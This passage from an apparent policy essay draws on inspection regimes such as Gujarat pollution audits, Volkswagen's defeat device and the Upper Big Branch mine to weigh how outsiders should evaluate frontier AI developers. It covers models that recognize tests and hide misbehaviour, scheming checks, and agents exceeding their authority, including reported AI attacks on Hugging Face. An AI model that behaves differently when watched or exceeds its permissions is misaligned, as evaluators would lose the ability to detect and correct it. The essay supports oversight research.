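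Because the regulator chose which workplaces to inspect at random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors visiting places that were already about to improve. The result supports a minimum level of inspection for every frontier developer, including those that nobody suspects. But the study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so it doesn't show whether a fourth visit in a year adds much to the third. The worst AI accidents, unlike workplace injuries, may also be too rare for anyone to measure a 9 per cent improvement.

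In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan examined the value of extra inspections, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They roughly doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. These factories complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the rest.

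To work out why, the researchers used a statistical model of how the regulator and the factories behaved. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. It might inspect some of these ten times a year, while it inspected half of all factories less than once a year. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result, but both suggest that a quota can waste inspectors' time if it sends them to places where they expect to find nothing.

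The two studies are compatible. A first inspection in a dangerous industry seems to do some good even when inspectors don't suspect a particular problem, while extra inspections do more good if inspectors can choose where to go. A quota should therefore guarantee some inspection of every developer and every listed risk, but leave inspectors time for inspections they choose.

Suppose outsiders have 200 working days a year for Model X. A rule could guarantee 20 days for each of the seven named risks, in line with the evaluators' voluntary standard. That would use 140 days and leave 60 for the evaluators to spend where they saw reason to worry, including on risks nobody had listed. A trigger modelled on the methane rule could add days as the hazard grew, for example whenever the number of agents able to change code on the company's servers doubled.

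The 60 free days would be valuable only if the evaluators chose well. The regulator in Gujarat had poor information about pollution but still chose better than chance, and the researchers estimated that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. AI evaluators who could see incident reports, monitoring alerts and records of internal use would have a good basis for choosing. If they saw only what the developer selected, they would probably spend the free days on the same risks as everyone else.

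## Deciding when to inspect and whether to give notice

An operator that knows when inspectors will come can take more care that day than on others. The inspectors' findings may then be accurate but poor evidence of how the operator usually works.

### Air monitors that ran one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air. To save money, it lets many monitoring stations sample only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for highways, so local officials have a strong interest in low readings.

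*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare particle pollution on the one day in six when stations sampled the air with pollution on the other five. The study covered 1,193 stations from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on sampled days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap did not appear around stations that sampled daily, or around stations that sampled every six days but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When a station closed, the gap around it disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days it would have sampled.

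The average gap of 1.6 per cent is small, but the gap exceeded 7 per cent after a month in which a county's particle level was above the annual standard, and there was almost no gap after months of clean air. On sampled days, cities were also 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. This suggests that local governments contributed to the gap, although Zou estimates that the sampling schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

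The gap around stations that sampled every third day was too small to distinguish from chance. Random dates would address the problem without extra samples, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates would be harder to administer.

Even daily monitoring can fail if the local government controls the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with officials' own forecasts of bad air. They found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

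### How Volkswagen's cars recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test, so the company did not need to know the test date. In the official laboratory test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software checked for these conditions using signals such as steering position, speed and how long the engine had run. When the signals matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

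Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted to the software in September 2015.

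Since September 2017, new types of car in the European Union have had to pass both a laboratory test and a road test. A driver takes the car through city, country and motorway traffic for about 90 to 120 minutes. European officials had started work on the road test before the scandal, but the scandal made it much harder for carmakers to resist. Traffic and weather make road measurements less exact, and the first version of the rule let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Even with that generous allowance, the road test would have caught a car emitting 15 times the permitted amount.

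### Warnings at Upper Big Branch

American mine inspectors must arrive unannounced, but at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, staff at the surface warned the miners underground that inspectors were coming. On 5 April 2010, burning methane set off a coal dust explosion there that killed 29 miners. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) interviewed 269 people and concluded that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had regularly given these warnings.

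A guard at the gate alerted the dispatcher, who called the foremen by radio or mine phone. Before the inspector reached them, crews spread rock dust, which stops coal dust from burning, and tightened the curtains that direct air to the coal face. Managers sent more air to the section where the inspector was heading, which left less for miners elsewhere. If a crew couldn't fix a hazard in time, the foreman stopped work, so the inspector never saw the section in production.

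The operator also kept two sets of books. Safety+Health's *MSHA* reported that keeping several books is legal, but that the official one, which inspectors could read, had to list every hazard. Managers recorded some hazards only in a production and maintenance book, including the removal of water sprays that helped prevent the coal-cutting machine from igniting gas. Seven spray nozzles were missing when the mine exploded.

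Over the previous 15 months, inspectors had spent about 2,070 hours at the mine on regular inspections and had made 40 spot inspections for methane. They had also issued more orders for serious negligence there than at any other American coal mine in fiscal year 2009, so the warnings did not hide everything. MSHA had an interest in stressing the operator's deceit because it had failed to prevent the disaster, but a jury did convict the mine's former security chief of lying to investigators about the warnings.

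Miners had a legal right to demand an inspection, but for about four years none had complained to the agency about conditions underground. Many told investigators that they had feared losing their jobs. If an AI regulator sets up a confidential line for developers' staff, it should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that there are no problems.

### The breast implant certifier

A tip helped expose Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold roughly 300,000 breast implants worldwide. European law let manufacturers choose the private body that certified their products, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a report by the French health products regulator Afssaps, states that TÜV Rheinland reviewed the implant's design and then audited PIP about once a year, and that PIP had to declare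 any change in raw materials.

PIP secretly filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, so staff could hide the silicone and related paperwork before the auditors came. In March 2010, after an unusual number of implants had ruptured, two French health inspectors visited the factory on a tip. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that they noticed six discarded containers of industrial silicone along an outside wall. According to the version of the article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, PIP's founder told police that about 75 per cent of the implants contained the unapproved gel.

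Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a certifier. The EU court held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read business records, though it had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. But a certifier that announces its visits and doesn't read invoices is unlikely to find such evidence.

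The ruling left the question of TÜV Rheinland's liability to national law. A French court cleared the company of negligence in 2015, but France's top court ordered a retrial in 2018 (Hielard and Taix, 2018). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* stresses that the criminal courts had found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits of device manufacturers, and a regulation that has applied since May 2021 requires them at least once every five years. The certifier must keep its schedule secret from the manufacturer and test a sample of devices. Five years is a long interval, and PIP might have passed a single surprise audit, though a test of its gel would have been harder to evade.

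### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC has stationed inspectors permanently at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. These "resident inspectors" have offices on site, and a plant has usually had at least two. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees, once they have met the security and radiation requirements. They can walk into the control room, attend planning meetings and read the reports that staff file about faulty equipment. The rules also forbid plant staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

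An inspector who spends years with the same people may start to share their view of what is normal. The NRC has generally limited a posting at one plant to seven years, and supervisors visit to check that inspectors remain objective. The drawback of the limit is that a new inspector needs time to learn the plant and find out which of its staff speak frankly.

Two people also cannot watch hundreds of employees day and night or see inside a running reactor. Being at the plant every day gives inspectors more chances to see warning signs, but they can still fail to understand them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had worked there throughout, and the NRC knew that acid had been leaking but did not recognize how serious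 it was.

Several METR researchers have worked inside AI companies for weeks at a time, but none has had a permanent post like a resident inspector's. A regulator that created such posts would probably have to rotate people more often than every seven years. AI companies and evaluators also hire from the same small group of specialists, so an inspector may be thinking about a future job at an AI company.

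### Models that recognize tests

An unannounced visit can catch a company's staff unprepared, but it won't help if the model recognizes a test. This can happen without the model planning it. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* describes a simulation of evolution in which the simulated creatures came to distinguish the test environment from the "real" one and hid unwanted behaviour during tests. Removing the creatures that misbehave during a test may leave some that misbehave only elsewhere. Developers could make the same mistake by repeatedly training a model on the results of one kind of test.

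In 2025 experiments, leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing tests in one of its models that year, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Astra's frequent mentions of tests in 2026 are harder to interpret, because a model may mention a test without changing its behavior, or notice one without mentioning it.

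How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose Model X breaks its rules in 2 per cent of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. The next table shows what evaluators would measure.

| Share of test runs in which Model X suspects a test | Rule-breaking that evaluators measure | True rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Half | 1% | 2% |
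| 95% | 0.1% | 2% |
| All | 0% | 2% |

If Model X suspects a test in half of the runs, the result is wrong by a factor of two, which evaluators could accept for most purposes, but at 95 per cent it is wrong by a factor of 20. If Model X wrote down its suspicions, evaluators could set those runs aside and use the rest. If it stopped writing them down, they would need records of real internal use, the equivalent of the road test of Volkswagen's cars. Such records are messier than a designed test and may rarely show serious misbehaviour.

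### Testing before the company uses the model

Most outside testing of AI models happens shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this timing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but not a model that could harm the public while it is still inside the company. The model could be stolen, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue its own goals during training or internal use. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face confirmed part of this argument.

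METR also points out that some of these risks are easier to undo than others. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff from using it, but someone can steal the model as soon as it exists, even if nobody is using it. Security therefore has to be in place before training produces a model worth stealing.

METR still considers testing before release necessary, but wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies check for "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) even earlier, before any internal use of a highly advanced system. They also propose a system card for internal use, which the company would share with selected staff and government agencies. They examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the EU and found that "deploy"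 could usually cover more than a public or commercial release. Regulators may therefore be able to regulate internal use under some existing texts, though a company would surely contest that reading in court.

It is hard to tell when internal use of a model becomes "widespread." Engineers try out versions of a model throughout training, and a company could keep the number of users just below any limit. The model's permissions would be a better trigger for inspection than its number of users. For example, a rule could require an outside test before a model may change code on the company's servers or run overnight without supervision. The test would delay the developer each time it wanted to grant such a permission, but the developer could keep using the model for less dangerous work.

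### When notice matters

Outside evaluators cannot do all their work unannounced, because the developer may have to prepare a version of the model without refusals, a secure room and a lot of computing power for them. Advance notice does fairly little harm to a test of what a model can do at its best, provided the evaluators can confirm they have the same model as the developer's staff. It does much more harm to a check of everyday practice, such as who can switch off a filter.

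Suppose a team gives Model X's agents dangerous permissions for 30 days in the middle of a 91-day quarter. An evaluator who visits on one random day has a 33 per cent chance of arriving while the permissions are active. Four random days raise the chance to about 80 per cent, but four consecutive days raise it only to about 38 per cent. A developer that knew the dates could reduce the chance to zero by turning the permissions off before the visit.

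AI evaluators have one advantage over mine inspectors, who cannot go back and measure the air on a past day. Computers can log every permission and action, so an evaluator could announce a visit and then ask for the records of randomly chosen days from the past quarter. The notice would come too late for the developer to change how it behaved on those days. This depends on the logs being complete and on staff being unable to edit them, because a developer could otherwise give the evaluator false records.

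For a public model, evaluators could also open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, to help them check whether customers get the same model and filters as the official testers.

### Which timing reaches which risk

The table compares four times when outsiders could examine Model X, assuming that the visits at intervals are unannounced and that evaluators can read internal logs.

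| Risk from Model X (weight) | Before release | At intervals | After an incident | Continuous presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse (25) | Yes, for customers | Yes, if filters have weakened | Possibly too late | Partly, through staff use |
| Cyber misuse (20) | Yes, for customers | Yes, if filters have weakened | Yes, after some harm | Partly, through staff use |
| Agents exceeding their authority inside the company (20) | Too late | Partly, through logs | Yes, if someone notices | Yes |
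| Agents exceeding their authority after release (10) | Partly, since customers add tools | Yes | Yes, if someone notices | Partly |
| Theft of the model (10) | Too late | Yes, with trial break-ins | Too late | Partly |
| Automated AI research (5) | Too late | Partly | Unlikely, since there may be no incident | Yes |
| Mass manipulation (5) | Partly | Yes, through records of use | Unlikely, since it is hard to notice | Hardly |
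| Unlisted risks (5) | Hardly | Partly | Often the first sign | Partly |

Testing before release comes too late for three risks that together carry 35 of the 100 points. Two of them, worth 25 points, concern internal use. Running the same test when agents first receive wide permissions would cover both and still produce results before customers got the model. The developer would need a shorter second test at release, because filters and tools may have changed since the first. The third risk is theft, and to address it outsiders would have to test the company's security before training finished.

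Inspections after incidents can go deeper than any other kind. Investigators at the Upper Big Branch mine reviewed about 88,000 pages and found a second set of books that ordinary inspectors had not seen. But someone has to notice the incident first, and Anthropic took about seven months to find an intrusion that one of its models committed in January 2026. An inspection after the incident can also come too late to be useful if the incident involves a stolen model or a biological weapon.

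Continuous presence is most valuable for evaluating agents inside the company and automated AI research, where conditions can change from day to day. It adds much less for mass manipulation, which happens among the model's users. If a regulator had only two resident evaluators for Model X, they should spend most of their time on how the company uses its own agents and leave the public product to colleagues who can test it from outside.

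## Choosing and paying the evaluator

An inspector that the operator chooses and pays has a reason not to report what it finds, and even a well-timed inspection is of little use if the findings go unreported. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from another experiment in Gujarat. The economists who tested extra inspections also changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, then checked the auditors' readings.

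### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court ordered Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit an independent audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured a fixed list of pollutants and sent a standard report to the state regulator. The rules looked fairly strict. For example, an audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports.

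In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

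1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

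The other factories kept the old system, and late in the second year the researchers had a sample of these factories' readings repeated too. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeats. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory complying.

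The new system made these false reports about 80 per cent less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better auditors joining the experiment.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened a factory with closure or cut off its electricity unless its pollution was far over the limit. The size of the average reduction is less certain than the effect on false reports, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old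 system account for part of it. If the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, the reduction shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not determine how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. An auditor that was not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency so that factories would hire it again. A regulator that copied only the central pool could not count on the same results.

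The factories could not remove a pollutant from the official list, but their auditors narrowed the scope by not measuring pollutants on it. An evaluator whose income depends on the company it evaluates may therefore skip required tests.

Repeat measurements would suit some AI tests. A second evaluator could run the same hacking tasks on the same version of a model and compare the scores. If the first evaluator reports 50 sets of results and has falsified five of them, a second evaluator that repeats ten sets chosen at random has about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the false ones. A judgement, such as the conclusion that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, is much harder to repeat, because a second team would have to examine the evidence and reach its own view.

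### Who could still narrow the scope

The table compares five ways to choose and pay an AI evaluator. Some can be combined, as random assignment and a pooled fund were in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Example | Who could still narrow the scope, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | Accenture's work at Anthropic | The developer, through the contract and the prospect of renewing it |
| The evaluator takes no payment | METR | The developer, by refusing access; donors, by funding work on some risks and not others |
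| A pooled fund pays | The Gujarat experiment | Whoever runs the fund, by setting fees too low for a full test |
| The state assigns the evaluator | California's recommendations of November 2026 | The evaluator, by doing the least that the standard allows |
| A government body does the work | The UK's AI Security Institute | Ministers, through its budget and priorities; the developer, if access is voluntary |

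On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They will test models and safeguards, and Anthropic expects such evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

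Anthropic and Accenture also do other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its Claude models, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. A damaging report on Claude's safety could therefore hurt Accenture's consulting business.

On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's payment should not depend on what it finds.

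Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. But the conditions quoted would allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, and the evaluator's income can still depend indirectly on its findings if the developer decides whether to renew the contract. Gujarat's auditors had the same reason to please their clients. A multi-year contract that the developer could not end early would reduce this pressure, though the evaluator might still hope for another contract.

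Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the company thinks long-term funding should come from a pool or from government, and that it plans to try different funding arrangements until then. The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects frontier developers to work with several evaluators at once. Having several evaluators would help more if they examined the same risks independently than if Anthropic gave each of them a different part of the work and no one else could see which risks were left out.

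METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations. *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free computing credits. According to *Why donate?*, METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its policy used to be looser. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

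Refusing payment doesn't remove every doubt about an evaluator's independence. The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In such a small field, personal ties are harder to rule out than payments, so METR's policy of also disclosing any conflicts it cannot remove is sensible.

A developer can also influence an evaluator it doesn't pay. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Donors also influence which risks get studied. METR's donors support an organization that mostly studies loss of control, so their money pays for little work on a risk such as mass manipulation.

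A pooled fund would break the direct link between a developer and its evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the origins of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because the association insured the boilers it inspected, it had a financial reason to inspect them carefully. However, who pays can matter more than an inspector's name or tradition, since TÜV Rheinland later certified PIP's breast implants as a contractor that PIP had chosen.

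AI developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and its managers would hire the evaluators. If developers controlled the fund's board, they could keep fees low or direct the money toward risks that worried them least. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this danger, because the researchers raised the money themselves. A law could set the contributions, and a public body could set the fees.

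California has considered having officials assign evaluations to verifiers. Random assignment would work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three organizations can test a model for biological dangers, each developer will soon know them all, and each evaluator will know that it will evaluate the same developers again. A developer could also object to an evaluator over secrecy or competence, so officials would need to limit how many it could reject.

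Frequent rotation would also waste what evaluators learn about a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to a frontier developer, whose internal tools and records may take weeks to understand. Keeping the same evaluator for two or three years, while another organization repeats some of the tests, seems a reasonable compromise.

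A government body doesn't depend on developers' fees or private donors, and it can hold secrets that a private firm cannot. But politicians who want a national AI industry to grow may not want to fund an evaluator that reports problems with it. Britain had a similar conflict before the Piper Alpha disaster, when the department that promoted oil production also oversaw offshore safety. Public funding doesn't guarantee access to models either. For example, Anthropic withheld one from the UK institute.

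Governments can also pay outside organizations to evaluate AI systems. METR lists the UK institute among its funders and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. If such contracts became a large part of an evaluator's income, its independence from government would also need monitoring.

For mandatory tests, it is probably best for the state to assign the evaluator and for a compulsory pool to fund the work. This comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, and it leaves the developer the fewest ways to reward a lenient evaluator. Evaluators funded by donations would still be useful, because they can examine risks that officials have overlooked.

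### How much outsiders could do in a year

Until 2026, the sums available for outside evaluation were small relative to the size of the companies being examined. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a charitable funding initiative, raised about $38 million for METR and the research organization RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million. An AI-written summary in Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* gives METR's 2025 budget as $8.2 million, a plausible figure from a weak source. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of the organization's three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026.

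Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan would average $200 million a year, roughly 24 times that 2025 budget. If each of Model X's seven named risks needed a programme the size of one of METR's, the seven programmes would cost about $35 million a year. These figures are too rough for setting a levy, but they suggest that large developers could afford thorough outside testing.

Skilled people are scarcer than money. METR names at least 25 technical staff on its website. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing a single risk, automated AI research, which took 44 person-weeks if they worked full time. Doing the same for seven risks at four companies would take 1,232 person-weeks. Twenty-five people working 46 weeks a year can supply 1,150, so the staff METR names could not do it in a year, even if they stopped all their other work and knew as much about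 biology as they do about software.

Later assessments might go faster, and some risks need less work. Still, the calculation shows why the evaluators' voluntary standard of 20 days per risk should be a minimum.

AI developers also compete with evaluators for staff. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, which makes evaluators expensive. Tom's Guide repeats a documentary film's figures of more than 20,000 people working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focused on AI safety. The safety figure is probably too low, because Brundage and colleagues counted a few hundred people in outside evaluation alone. Even if the number were 1,000, developers would have 20 times as many people.

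The next table estimates how deeply private evaluators could examine Model X in a year. The depths are guesses that assume the developer cooperates and the evaluators aren't busy with other companies.

| Risk from Model X (weight) | Depth that private evaluators could reach | What others would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse (25) | Half | Government: secret knowledge of weapons, and permission to work with dangerous materials |
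| Cyber misuse (20) | Full | Developer: a version without refusals |
| Agents exceeding their authority inside the company (20) | Full | Developer: logs and access to its monitoring |
| Agents exceeding their authority after release (10) | Full | Developer: records of how customers use agents |
| Theft of the model (10) | Half | Government: knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break in |
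| Automated AI research (5) | Full | Developer: internal code and figures on staff productivity |
| Mass manipulation (5) | Half | Developer: records of users' conversations |
| Unlisted risks (5) | Not counted | Unknown |

On these guesses, private evaluators could reach 75 per cent coverage by weight and depth, compared with 32.5 per cent now. Coverage would rise to 92.5 per cent if government specialists completed the work on weapons and theft. Most of the gain comes from letting outsiders examine agents, which METR has already done inside companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a four-company assessment that used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges.

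Those percentages are for one developer. If four or five developers needed the same work at once, evaluators would have to choose among them, and risks inside the companies would be hardest to cover because assessing them takes the most time on site. Government specialists in weapons could move between companies more easily, since much of their knowledge applies to every model.

### Whether a mandate would produce real tests

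If a law next year required outside tests of every listed risk, qualified evaluators might not be able to meet the demand. Less qualified firms might then sell cheap reports that satisfied the law without testing much.

In Gujarat, the audit requirement was 13 years old when the experiment began, and factories could still buy a report for less than the cost of the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality. Factory owners sued to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on the audits, but they lost.

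Supporters of mandates reply that demand for evaluators will create a supply of them, and the same experiment offers some evidence for this. Once the pool offered a fee that covered the work, more auditors volunteered in both years than the researchers needed. Many were already in the market, and they reported far more accurately than before. A tentative estimate puts the new system's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at about $7,300.

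Auditors in Gujarat mainly lacked incentives to do the work properly. Frontier AI evaluation also lacks skills. There is an established procedure for measuring sulphur dioxide, but specialists still disagree about how to test whether a model is hiding its intentions. Higher fees can attract more people to run known tests, but they can't quickly produce reliable tests that don't exist yet.

The supply of AI evaluators has nevertheless begun to grow. Anthropic and Accenture announced their plan six days after Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic. METR reported that donations and strong interest from candidates had enabled it to hire more researchers, including some from leading doctoral programmes. Miles Brundage, first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. *Former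 OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported its launch in January. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees, and that business customers and insurers could push developers toward audits even without a law.

Most of this is still funding and plans. Faculty's staff would have to find problems that Anthropic missed, or confirm Anthropic's claims in a way that others can check, before Accenture's investment could show that demand for external evaluation creates supply.

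A legislature could avoid the worst of the shortage by starting with the risks for which evaluators already exist, such as cyber misuse and agents inside the company. It could announce dates for the others a year or two ahead to give firms a reason to train people. Each evaluator should also have to publish its fee and the number of days it worked. If an evaluator charged less than the tests would cost to run, as Gujarat's auditors did, the regulator would know to investigate it first. If no qualified evaluator were available for a risk, the official record should list that risk as untested, which would be more useful than a routine approval.

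## Securing access and the right to publish

The public will learn little from an evaluation if the developer controls what the evaluator may see and publish, even if the developer neither chose nor paid the evaluator. Suppose a law listed certain risks and required outsiders to test Model X for all of them. The developer could give them the filtered public version for a week, let them speak to only two managers, and insist on approving their report. The evaluation would formally cover every listed risk, but the public would know hardly more than before.

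### What an evaluator can see

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can test | Security cost |
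|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | The model's answers and written reasoning; versions without refusals or filters; a summary of the developer's own tests; at least 20 business days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Low, though a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version without refusals |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | The probability of each word the model might produce; the filters' responses; the ability to train the model further; details of the developer's test methods | How likely rare answers are; what extra training brings out; whether safeguards survive a targeted attack | The evaluator could work out parts of the model's design, and a leak of the weaknesses it found could help attackers |
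| AL3 ("white-box") | The model's internal activity; the filters themselves; the contents of the training data; full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour; deliberate underperformance; whether the developer reported its tests accurately | Highest, since the evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model |

The step from AL1 to AL2 matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose Model X gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see the probability of each word could multiply those probabilities to get the chance of that answer. This works for only one wording at a time, so the evaluator would still need ordinary questioning.

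Based on what companies have made public, Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1 access, and they think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. By their measure, the testing of Astra was shallow mainly because it was short. SecureBio had roughly AL1 access for four days and Apollo for three, instead of 20. Deeper access would not have made up for this, because evaluators need more time to use it.

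The three access levels cover tests of what a model can do, but not records of how the company's staff use the model or conversations with those staff. Even with AL3 access, evaluators could not tell whether Model X's agents had exceeded their authority inside the company last month, a risk that carries 20 of Model X's 100 points.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires evaluators to have "sufficient technical access" to assess the property they are testing. It also recommends sharing relevant information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses. It does not specify which kind of access each test needs, so a developer and an evaluator could both cite it in a dispute over what is sufficient.

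Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve. They recommend the first of their "AI Assurance Levels" as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers, because the higher levels need techniques that are not ready. A published grade would make it harder for a company to present a brief check as a thorough one.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

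The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face is the best-documented example of how access terms affect a finding. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their access terms along with their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

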